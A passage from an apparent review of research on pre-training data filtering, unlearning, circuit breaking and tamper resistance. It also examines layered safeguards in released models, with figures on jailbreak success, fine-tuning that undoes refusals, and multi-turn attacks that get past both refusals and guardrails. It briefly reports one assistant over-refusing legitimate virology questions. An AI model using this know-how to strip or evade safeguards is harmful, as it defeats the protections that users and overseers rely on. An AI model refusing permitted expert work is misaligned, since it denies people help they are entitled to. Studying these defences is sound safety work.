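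The model that never switched performed poorly, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone weakens refusals. This doesn't show that lack of knowledge about harm was the cause, because the model also wasn't trained on any of the refusals in the corpus.

The study's internal measurements seem to weaken the knowledge explanation. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate safe from harmful text using each model's internal activity. The classifiers separated the two most cleanly in models that switched earliest, but with ordinary sampling those models were usually not the safest. A model can therefore represent the difference quite well and still act on it less reliably than another model.

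The timing results are less certain. A model that switched at 60% had 240 billion tokens left, so it saw much less safety material than one that switched at the start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. But a moderate amount might work best regardless of when the model sees it. A fairer test would give every model the same amount of safety material and change only its position.

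Filtering for the whole run also reduced the model's general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the model that never switched scored 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for the model that switched at the start. Differences on the other capability tests were much smaller.

### Refusing medical questions without medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford found a case where filtering helped refusal training. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models, whose pre-training data had been filtered to remove medical content, and fine-tuned them to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary non-medical instructions normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new prompts of both kinds, using Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

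| Pre-training filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | almost none |
| Document filtering | only slightly above its rate on ordinary instructions | frequent |

The model trained with token removal had never seen most medical words during pre-training. Rathi and Radford think this made refusal easy to learn, because the model could refuse any prompt that contained unfamiliar words.

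Tests of the models' internal activity fit this explanation. Using this activity, simple classifiers could tell medical words from other words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models grew. But in small models (61 million parameters), token filtering made it much harder to tell texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. Those models could recognize medical text but hadn't learned much about the differences within medicine.

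Only token removal made refusal easier. Loss masking gave no advantage, and document filtering made the model refuse indiscriminately. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did best, but document filtering did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, so its earlier failure may depend partly on how the developer trains the refusals.

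The unfiltered model was also a weak baseline. If another model refused twice as often, the unfiltered one refused at most half of the health questions, even though it was trained to refuse them all. Commercial models refuse far more reliably, so better refusal training might have eliminated the difference between the two models.

The test also had no harmless prompts that resembled the ones to refuse. A model that reacts to unfamiliar words would probably also refuse to proofread a novel set in a hospital. To prevent this, a developer would need to include harmless prompts like that one in the training set, as with the word "kill" in the earlier example, and the filtered model might then lose its advantage.

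### Topic and tone

Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the studies of toxicity. A medical question usually contains words that rarely appear elsewhere, so a model can recognise the topic without being able to answer. Toxic text often consists of common words, so a model can't recognise it from unfamiliar words. Its toxicity depends on how the words are combined, who is speaking and about whom.

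A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large this difference could be. Suppose the word "catheter" appears in 1 in 50 medical questions and 1 in 100,000 other questions. If both kinds of question are equally common, a question with this word is 2,000 times as likely to be medical as not. Now suppose the word "they" is twice as common in toxic posts as in harmless ones. Reaching the same confidence would take 11 independent clues of that strength. A model has to learn many such clues from the examples that a toxicity filter removes.

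This explains fairly well why Rathi and Radford's result differs from those of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues. It explains the results on harmful requests less well, because such requests include both kinds. A model can often recognise a request for malware by its topic, but a request for a scam email, which *Llama 2* uses as an example, contains only ordinary words, so the model has to recognise the intent.

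The method of filtering may matter just as much. The studies that found a drawback removed whole documents or, in Li and colleagues' case, compared corpora with different sources. Document filtering also did poorly in Rathi and Radford's main experiment, even though medicine is a clear topic. This may be because it leaves many medical words in other documents, so the model is exposed to the vocabulary but doesn't learn the subject well. The weapons filters described earlier also remove documents, so the good result for token removal offers their developers little reassurance.

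Safe completions probably require more knowledge than refusals do. A model has to know something about a poison, including which details matter, to explain its uses and legal controls while leaving out the dangerous steps. A model that only detects an unfamiliar subject can refuse but can't give such an explanation. A developer could keep general descriptions of the danger in the corpus and remove only the procedures, much as Maini and colleagues' rephrasing does for other harmful text.

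### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies varied both what the filter removed and how it removed it. An experiment that varied both would need five versions of one corpus: the unfiltered one, two without a technical topic, and two without toxic text. In each pair, one version would lose whole documents and the other only the relevant tokens. The amounts removed should be similar, and every model should train on the same number of tokens.

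Each model would then get the same refusal training with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, which would test Meta's claim that unfiltered models need fewer examples. The test prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests on the same subjects and harmful requests reworded to avoid technical terms. The researchers should repeat the test after fine-tuning the models on something unrelated, such as mathematics, to see whether those that learned to refuse still do.

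If topic and tone explain the difference, filtering should weaken refusals of toxic requests but not technical ones, whichever filtering method the developer uses. If the method matters more, document filtering should weaken both kinds of refusal more than token removal does. If the models without technical knowledge refuse only because of unfamiliar words, they should fail to refuse the reworded requests.

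With three runs on each of the five corpora, such an experiment would cost under $6,000 at the scale Li and colleagues used. Each of their training runs took at most 192 GPU-hours, or less than $400 at $2 per GPU-hour. Larger models would cost more to train, but the results would be a better guide to the models people use.

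## What survives further training

Refusal training and data filtering can look the same when a developer releases a model, because in both cases a user who asks for a dangerous procedure doesn't get it. They may differ once someone trains the model further. That person may be trying to remove the safety measure, or may damage it by accident while making the model better at legal documents.

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safety measure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as a waiting time. In simplified form:

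$$\tau=\min\{\,t : L_F(\theta_t)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps of further training, $L_F$ is the loss on the target domain, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that counts as recovery, often the loss of a model without the safety measure. The value of $\tau$ depends on the model, the training data, the settings and the choice of $\epsilon$, so two studies can report very different figures for the same method. O'Brien and colleagues use the term "resistance" rather than "robustness" because they don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data.

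A shallow change leaves intact most of what the model learned in pre-training and alters only whether the model uses it. Undoing a deep change takes something closer to relearning the subject, because the change affects the knowledge itself.

### Why post-training tends to be shallow

Some early evidence came from small models with simple skills. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b in strings that always had one more b than a. A model that had barely practised counting b in pre-training learned the shortcut of counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin addition a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons could restore the original skill.

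They also trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then trained them on twists again. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories before the final stage, 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model, whose pre-training data had contained no stories with twists, also started at 12% but reached 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with twists in 81% of its stories against 75% for the first model.

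The control was effectively a small-scale filtered model, since its pre-training left out twists. This slowed the learning but didn't prevent it. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only about 16 stories, and some of the gaps could be chance. The direction of the difference is more certain, since all six versions of the fine-tuned model were ahead of the control after 30 steps.

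Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training is shallow in a more specific sense, in that it changes a model's predictions much more for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama 2 chat model opened 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even without safety training, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers only 2.1% to 16.4% of the time when the researchers began its response with a refusal phrase, compared with 68.6% when they did not.

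Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People don't write supervised fine-tuning examples that start helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for the text that would follow such an opening.

This also makes refusal training quick to undo. The loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, and its derivative with respect to the token's raw score is $-(1-p)$. If someone trains the model on harmful answers, a first token with a probability of 1% produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99, while a later token with a probability of 80% produces one of only 0.2. The first steps of training therefore mostly reverse the refusal. In Qi and colleagues' test, six steps raised the Llama 2 chat model's share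 of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

These models are now old, and later work has refined these findings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful response goes on, if researchers read them at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state can therefore still indicate harm long after the model has stopped acting on it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this. Its method trains the model to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. The difference from the model without this training then spreads over the whole assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

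Reasoning models trained with deliberative alignment write about the policy before they answer, so a theory based on stock opening phrases probably fits them less well. They could still lose their refusals quickly under further training.

### Returning to pre-trained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that safety training is fragile because there is so little of it. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and ask what happens to a large dataset $D_1$ (pre-training) and a small one $D_2$ (safety training) when someone adds a little new data. Their theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

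$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse the model's fit to dataset $D_i$ becomes. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, of which the softer one stretches further.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" reports experiments in which models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores dropped faster and ended up lower than those of models with less. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

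The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it assumes that the model fits all the data at once. Real training happens in stages, and fine-tuning has a large effect partly because it comes last. The experiments are more persuasive, though they don't show that the amount of data is the cause. But if Ji and colleagues are right, adding more refusal examples won't make refusals last, and what a model learned in pre-training matters a great deal because the model returns to it.

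### Post-training that targets knowledge

Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so methods that do aim at knowledge are a fairer comparison with filtering. The simplest is the kind of unlearning that raises the loss on unwanted text, known as gradient ascent. On its own it tends to damage the whole model, so developers usually add ordinary training on text they want to keep:

$$L(\theta)=-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

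A larger $\alpha$ protects more of the other knowledge. RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, works on the network's internal activity $h$ instead of its predictions:

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_F)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_R)-h_0(x_R)\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the activations on unwanted text $x_F$ towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second keeps the activations on other text $x_R$ close to $h_0$, the activations before unlearning.

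Circuit breaking, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced, has a similar second term but no fixed target. Its first term is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_F),\,h_0(x_F))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activity points the same way as the old and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activity on harmful text away from its original direction, so the model can no longer process that text normally. Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

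All of these methods start with a model that already has the knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether they remove it or hide it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949.

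To test for hidden knowledge, researchers had models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the dates of events, then retrained them on some of those facts and asked about the rest. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help a model date another, so anything it recalled about the rest must have survived in its weights. With all three unlearning methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original models' accuracy on the remaining facts, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge.

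Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. On four-option questions, a model that scored 70% before unlearning and 61.6% after retraining would have recovered 88% of its accuracy, but only 81% of its accuracy above chance. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there.

In 2026, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* still only conjectured that existing methods suppress the output while the internal representations keep the knowledge. Examining internal activity can't settle the question alone. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers find little knowledge in RMU models, yet people have still extracted it.

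### Filtering against circuit breaking

In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking on models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were mid-training data. Both methods targeted knowledge of biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself, which the study measured with the biology questions in WMDP.

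Llama 3.3 70B generated a list of about 6,000 keywords from 24,453 scientific papers. Both filters flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The "strong" filter removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter differed only in mid-training, where it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed 5.0% of mid-training documents.

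A model can score 46% on WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used 1,076 questions without showing the options, and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

Before any tampering, the filtered models scored near chance on the version without answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance and higher than the circuit-breaking models. The weak filter caused no clear loss of general knowledge, while the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

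The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The circuit-breaking models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still finished below the unfiltered model's score without this fine-tuning. In earlier work, post-training defences usually failed within a few hundred steps.

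Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. This may be the more useful result for open-weight models, because someone who adapts a model for harmless work could restore its dangerous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. The result also strongly suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, since Wikipedia is a poor source of specialist virology.

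### What the combination withstands

Filtering did badly in a test where the prompt supplied the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included them. Circuit breaking worked better, as those models often failed to give the answer even when the prompt contained it.

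| Defence | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on biology papers | Fine-tuning and facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Fails | Knowledge returns slowly | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Holds | Knowledge returns quickly | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Holds | As slow as with filtering, perhaps slower | Fails |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best overall. The combination also resisted direct disturbances of the model's internal activity and prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone did. But no combination withstood attacks that both fine-tuned the model and supplied facts in the prompt. This would be expected if fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, because filtering does not stop a model from using text in its prompt.

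O'Brien and colleagues think a search tool adds little risk in such cases because a person could run the same search without the model, though the person might still need help understanding the results.

The researchers also added documents with false biology to the mid-training data, hoping to improve on filtering. The documents worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

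None of the models in the study had been trained to refuse requests or to act as an assistant. The results therefore show how filtering combines with a method for suppressing knowledge, but not how it combines with refusal training, which is far more common in released models.

### A challenge to the result

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues used the same public models to argue that the advantage of filtering may be an artefact. Many different sets of weights can give a network exactly the same outputs, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product, but further training changes some sets faster than others. The researchers rewrote the weights of both models into equivalent sets and trained each version for 293 steps on WMDP biology.

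| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap completely on the training questions. The last row also shows a problem with measuring tamper resistance by speed alone. The rewritten unfiltered model had lost no knowledge, yet it did worse on held-out questions than the filtered one.

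The evidence from Rosati and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewriting closed only about 60% of the gap. The remaining six points could be noise, since each figure is an average of three runs that varied by several points. They also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form, when a fair test would use the fastest form of each. They stopped after 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues continued to 10,000.

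Their theoretical argument is stronger, and a tiny model illustrates it. Suppose the input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. With $a=0$, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at that point, so a single gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero. Even from this starting point, the model learns the task in one step because the input already has the right form.

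A filtered language model is in a similar position to the extent that the ordinary biology it has learned prepares it to learn what was filtered out. Lacking that knowledge at release therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it later. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, and their proof concerns what can be guaranteed, not how models typically behave.

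### Suppression during pre-training

A filter withholds text but doesn't train the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tested whether doing both makes knowledge harder to restore. They first removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. This applies unlearning during pre-training, when it can interfere with medical knowledge as it forms.

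They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
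| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, while adding RMU after pre-training made it only about 1.5 times as hard. The benefit of suppression grew with model size. This trend is promising, but it is uncertain because the researchers pre-trained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest.

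In the largest model, suppression had the side effect of raising the loss on correct biology answers by 0.59, more than document filtering alone but less than token removal. The loss on medical answers rose by 4.09, about seven times as much. With either filter, the medical loss rose only about three times as much as the biology loss.

The study also shows that a model's loss on medical text at release is a poor guide to its tamper resistance. RMU raised the loss on medical answers by 4.69, more than suppression did, but its effect disappeared after 0.15 million tokens of further training. In another test on the smallest model, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the optimizer uses to set its steps. Sharing them raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate, but the suppression was no harder to undo.

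Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the amount used to pre-train the model. But matching the loss on medical papers didn't restore all of the model's medical ability. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the model with document filtering alone.

### Why the studies disagree

The effect of filtering lasted through more than 305 million tokens of further training in one study and 0.10 million in the other, a difference of at least 3,000 times. A third study helps to explain why. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words, then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences.

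| Study | Largest model | Pre-training tokens | Test of recovery | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | Answers to biology questions | More than 305 million | More than 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | About 21 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
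| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. A model can lower its loss on medical papers partly by learning how they are written, but to answer a question about one experiment it needs to know the particular fact asked about. The measure can't explain all of the difference, because Maiwald and colleagues also used loss and their models needed far more training than Glarou and Jaggi's.

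Scale may matter too, but more in the amount of pre-training than in the number of parameters. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, document filtering became slightly easier to undo as models grew. But O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 27 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi used for their largest model, which gave O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model more opportunity to learn the target domain. A filtered model therefore had more to learn to match it.

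The domain is another likely cause. Medicine shares much of its language with the text that the filter keeps, so a model can learn it quickly. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well, and learned little about it from other families. Many WMDP questions about specific findings are probably closer to the viral proteins than to medicine. No study has varied the domain while keeping the model, the measure and the fine-tuning the same, so nobody knows how much each factor contributes.

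How hard researchers try to undo the filter also affects the result. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the settings that restored each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their settings, but they warn that someone else might do better, and Rosati and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists evaluation under realistic tampering as an open problem, separate from making models resistant to it.

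The studies agree more on which methods last longer than on how long they last. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering outlasted circuit breaking, and Rathi and Radford found that it outlasted RMU.

### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection, that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps has the hardware, code and skill to continue for thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs would cost about $50 in computing time. Undoing the filter in their own largest protein model cost between $47 and $79.

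These costs rise with model size. If a language model 100 times larger needed the same number of tokens, a run would cost about $5,000. In the protein models, the number of tokens needed also rose with size, so the cost could be higher. But even many times $5,000 would not stop a well-funded group.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the real obstacle is getting the data. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, about 4,000 times the estimated cost of the computing. Collecting truly dangerous text could be harder still, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret or was never written down.

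The $200,000 overstates this obstacle because it includes the work of experts who wrote test questions, which aren't needed to retrain a model. The papers already existed. As language models get better at finding and sorting documents, assembling such a collection should also get cheaper. Maiwald and colleagues left data costs out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

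The reply is more convincing when the knowledge is scarce. If only a few laboratories have the details of a technique, an outsider can't easily collect enough text to teach it to a model, and someone who has those details may not need the model's help. When the knowledge is spread over thousands of public papers, a filter mainly slows an attacker down. Even then, it can stop people who lack both the data and the skill to use it, and unlike circuit breaking, it protects against accidental recovery.

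That protection lasts only until someone more capable restores the missing knowledge and publishes the retrained weights. Anyone who downloads them no longer needs to collect the data or do the training.

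## How released models combine the layers

Retraining can undo the effects of data filtering, jailbreaks can get past refusal training, and guardrails miss some of what they should block. Developers of hosted models therefore use several measures at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This approach, called defence in depth, helps less when the measures fail on the same requests.

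### The arithmetic of layers

A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer fails. Let $K$ mean that the model knows enough to answer, $R$ that refusal fails, and $G$ that the guardrail misses the exchange. Then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(K)\,P(R\mid K)\,P(G\mid K,R)$$

Suppose filtering leaves 10% of hazardous questions answerable, refusal fails on 5%, and the guardrail misses 10%. If the failures are independent, multiplying these rates gives 5 harmful answers per 10,000 hazardous questions. If whatever defeats refusal also defeats the guardrail, the guardrail adds no protection and the number rises to 50.

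Refusal training and guardrails probably share some weaknesses because both react to the text of a conversation. Spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages, for example, can get past both. Data filtering is more likely to fail independently, because rewording a question doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, though a prompt can supply the missing facts.

The example assumes one attempt per question. Rewording a question gives an attacker another chance to get past refusal and the guardrail, but not the filter. If failures are independent, each attempt on an answerable question has a 0.5% chance of success, and 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. After 100 attempts per question, an unfiltered model would have answered 39% of hazardous questions, compared with 3.9% for the filtered one. More attempts would push the first figure towards 100%, but the second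 can't exceed 10%. About 95 of the 100 attempts would end in a refusal, which gives the developer of a hosted model plenty of chances to notice the user and close the account.

### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as the model behind Meta AI, its chat assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists protections at three stages: filtering the training data, safety-focused training, and guardrails in the product.

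Before launching Muse Spark, Meta measured what the model could do without safeguards. Experts wrote 44 tasks based on the obstacles that normally stop people from making or using chemical and biological weapons. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points. A version of the model trained to be helpful reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 planning and operations tasks. Meta concluded that the model without safeguards was likely "high risk" under its own framework, so it could not release the model until safeguards had lowered the risk.

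Meta found that experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and where to set the thresholds, so the scores are uncertain. It may matter more that the best of three open-weight models met the threshold on 9 of the 16 biological tasks, one more than Muse Spark. Meta's safeguards can stop people from getting this help from Muse Spark, but a similar amount was already available from a model that anyone could download.

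Meta doesn't specify what its data filter removed, but the filter evidently left most of the biology knowledge in place. Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, close to GPT-5.4's 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.1%. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering kept much smaller models near chance on a harder version of this test. A model as capable as Muse Spark can deduce or guess some answers, but it probably couldn't reach 88.4% if a filter had removed the subject. The first factor in the formula was therefore probably close to 1, so protection depended on the other layers.

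Meta describes four safeguards for chemistry and biology. Refusals stop individual requests, including dual-use ones with high potential for misuse. Training against jailbreaks is meant to keep the refusals working when someone disguises a request. Other mechanisms deter users who keep trying. Monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, which can reveal a plan that no single message would. Meta keeps some of its measures secret.

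The refusals work well on direct requests. BioTIER, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, is a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Meta AI refused 98.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, while the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 refused 21.2% and 13.3%. When Meta added well-known jailbreaks to the prompts, Meta AI still refused between 92.6% and 99.2%, depending on the jailbreak. Meta ran this test on the deployed system, so the scores don't separate the effect of the trained refusals from that of the guardrails.

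Such caution can make an assistant less useful to scientists. Meta AI also refused 86.7% of 63 virology troubleshooting questions that SecureBio had labeled too risky to answer, while GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%. A virologist with a failed experiment could easily get help from GPT-5.4 but not from Meta AI.

### Persistent attackers

Muse Spark did much worse against attackers who adapt. Meta's test has 202 harmful requests in ten areas, such as violent crime. For each request, Meta tried increasingly strong attacks until one worked. It began with the plain request, then used 23 published jailbreak templates, simple strategies that people use, and prompts up to a page long. Finally, it used a language model that could hold conversations of up to five turns and learn from its failed attempts. The attacks succeeded on 44.6% of the requests for Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for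 Claude Opus 4.6.

The 44.6% is for Muse Spark alone. The deployed assistant, with its guardrails, did worse, at 52.0%. Meta traced most of the difference to the system prompt, whose detailed product instructions made the model more likely to comply and sometimes conflicted with the safety policy it had learned. The rate had been 63% before Meta revised the prompt. Anthropic's system prompt for claude.ai, by contrast, made its models safer. The Muse Spark results contradict the assumption behind the multiplication in the example, that adding a layer can't make the others fail more often.

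The real risk was probably lower than 52.0% suggests. Meta gave the attacker direct access without misuse monitoring, while the public could only use a monitored chat interface. The model that judged the answers also counted too many attacks as successes. After Meta improved the judge, the original model's measured attack success rate fell from 44.6% to 25.2%, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The rate for Muse Spark 1.1, the successor released in July, was 0.5%.

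Meta measured that large improvement without guardrails, so it must come from the model itself. But the test had been widely known inside Meta for months, and new attacks could still work. When Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 on requests about hacking, other attackers succeeded more often.

### Tests with one layer removed

To learn what a layer contributes, a developer has to test the system with and without it. Meta did this for hacking requests in July. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1:

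| Test | Attack | Model alone | With guardrails | Share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-Guard Bench | Single message | 2.8% | 1.2% | 43% |
| Poly-Guard Bench | Conversation | 11.2% | 6.9% | 62% |
| CyberBench | Single message | 3.0% | 0.8% | 27% |
| CyberBench | Conversation | 9.0% | 4.6% | 51% |
| RedCode | Single message | 8.0% | 7.0% | 88% |
| RedCode | Conversation | 12.0% | 12.0% | 100% |

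The success rates for conversations stayed between 4.6% and 12%. They would have fallen to about 1% if the guardrails had missed 10% of attacks independently of refusal, as in the example. Attacks that got past the refusal training apparently often got past the guardrails too. With a miss rate of 50%, the example would produce 25 harmful answers per 10,000 questions, five times as many as with independent failures.

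The last column is only a rough measure of this overlap. The attackers adapted to each version separately, so the attacks that beat the guarded version may not be the ones that beat the model alone. The guardrails may also have a high miss rate on all hacking requests, not just those that get past refusal. This may be true for RedCode, because some of its tasks ask for a function with an ordinary-looking flaw, such as a missing length check. A classifier may have trouble distinguishing these requests from normal programming requests.

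The guardrails also made the system refuse more harmless security requests. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 10.1% to 11.7% in chat, and from 4.7% to 9.0% in tasks for AI agents.

Outside testers found a case where one layer hid the failure of another. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The system always refused with every safeguard on, but an early version rarely refused with the biology classifiers off. The classifiers were responsible for nearly all the refusals, which testing only the finished product could not have revealed.

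SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, including one that refused every request in the test. Developers can evidently fix a gap in refusals in about a week.

Removing a layer completely can be difficult. Even the version of Muse Spark that Meta trained only to be helpful refused some of the weapons tasks, because its training still included some safety data. The evaluators had to jailbreak it with a modified system prompt and exclude the remaining refusals.

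None of these tests removed the data filter, which would have required pre-training a second model. Moonshot's two builds of Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest, but they differed only in the data used for later training stages.

### What the system cards reveal about filtering

Developers publish much more about how their models respond than about what they removed from the training data. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers data and training in about a page and safe completions in about five. Anthropic says in its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it cleaned and filtered the data with methods "including deduplication and classification", a description that could apply to a filter for either weapons knowledge or spam.

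Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who protect critical software. At launch, Anthropic warned that models of this class pose a substantial risk because of their abilities in cybersecurity and biological research, so any filtering of the pre-training data didn't remove those abilities. The difference between the two products comes from safeguards applied after pre-training. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

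### Evidence from use

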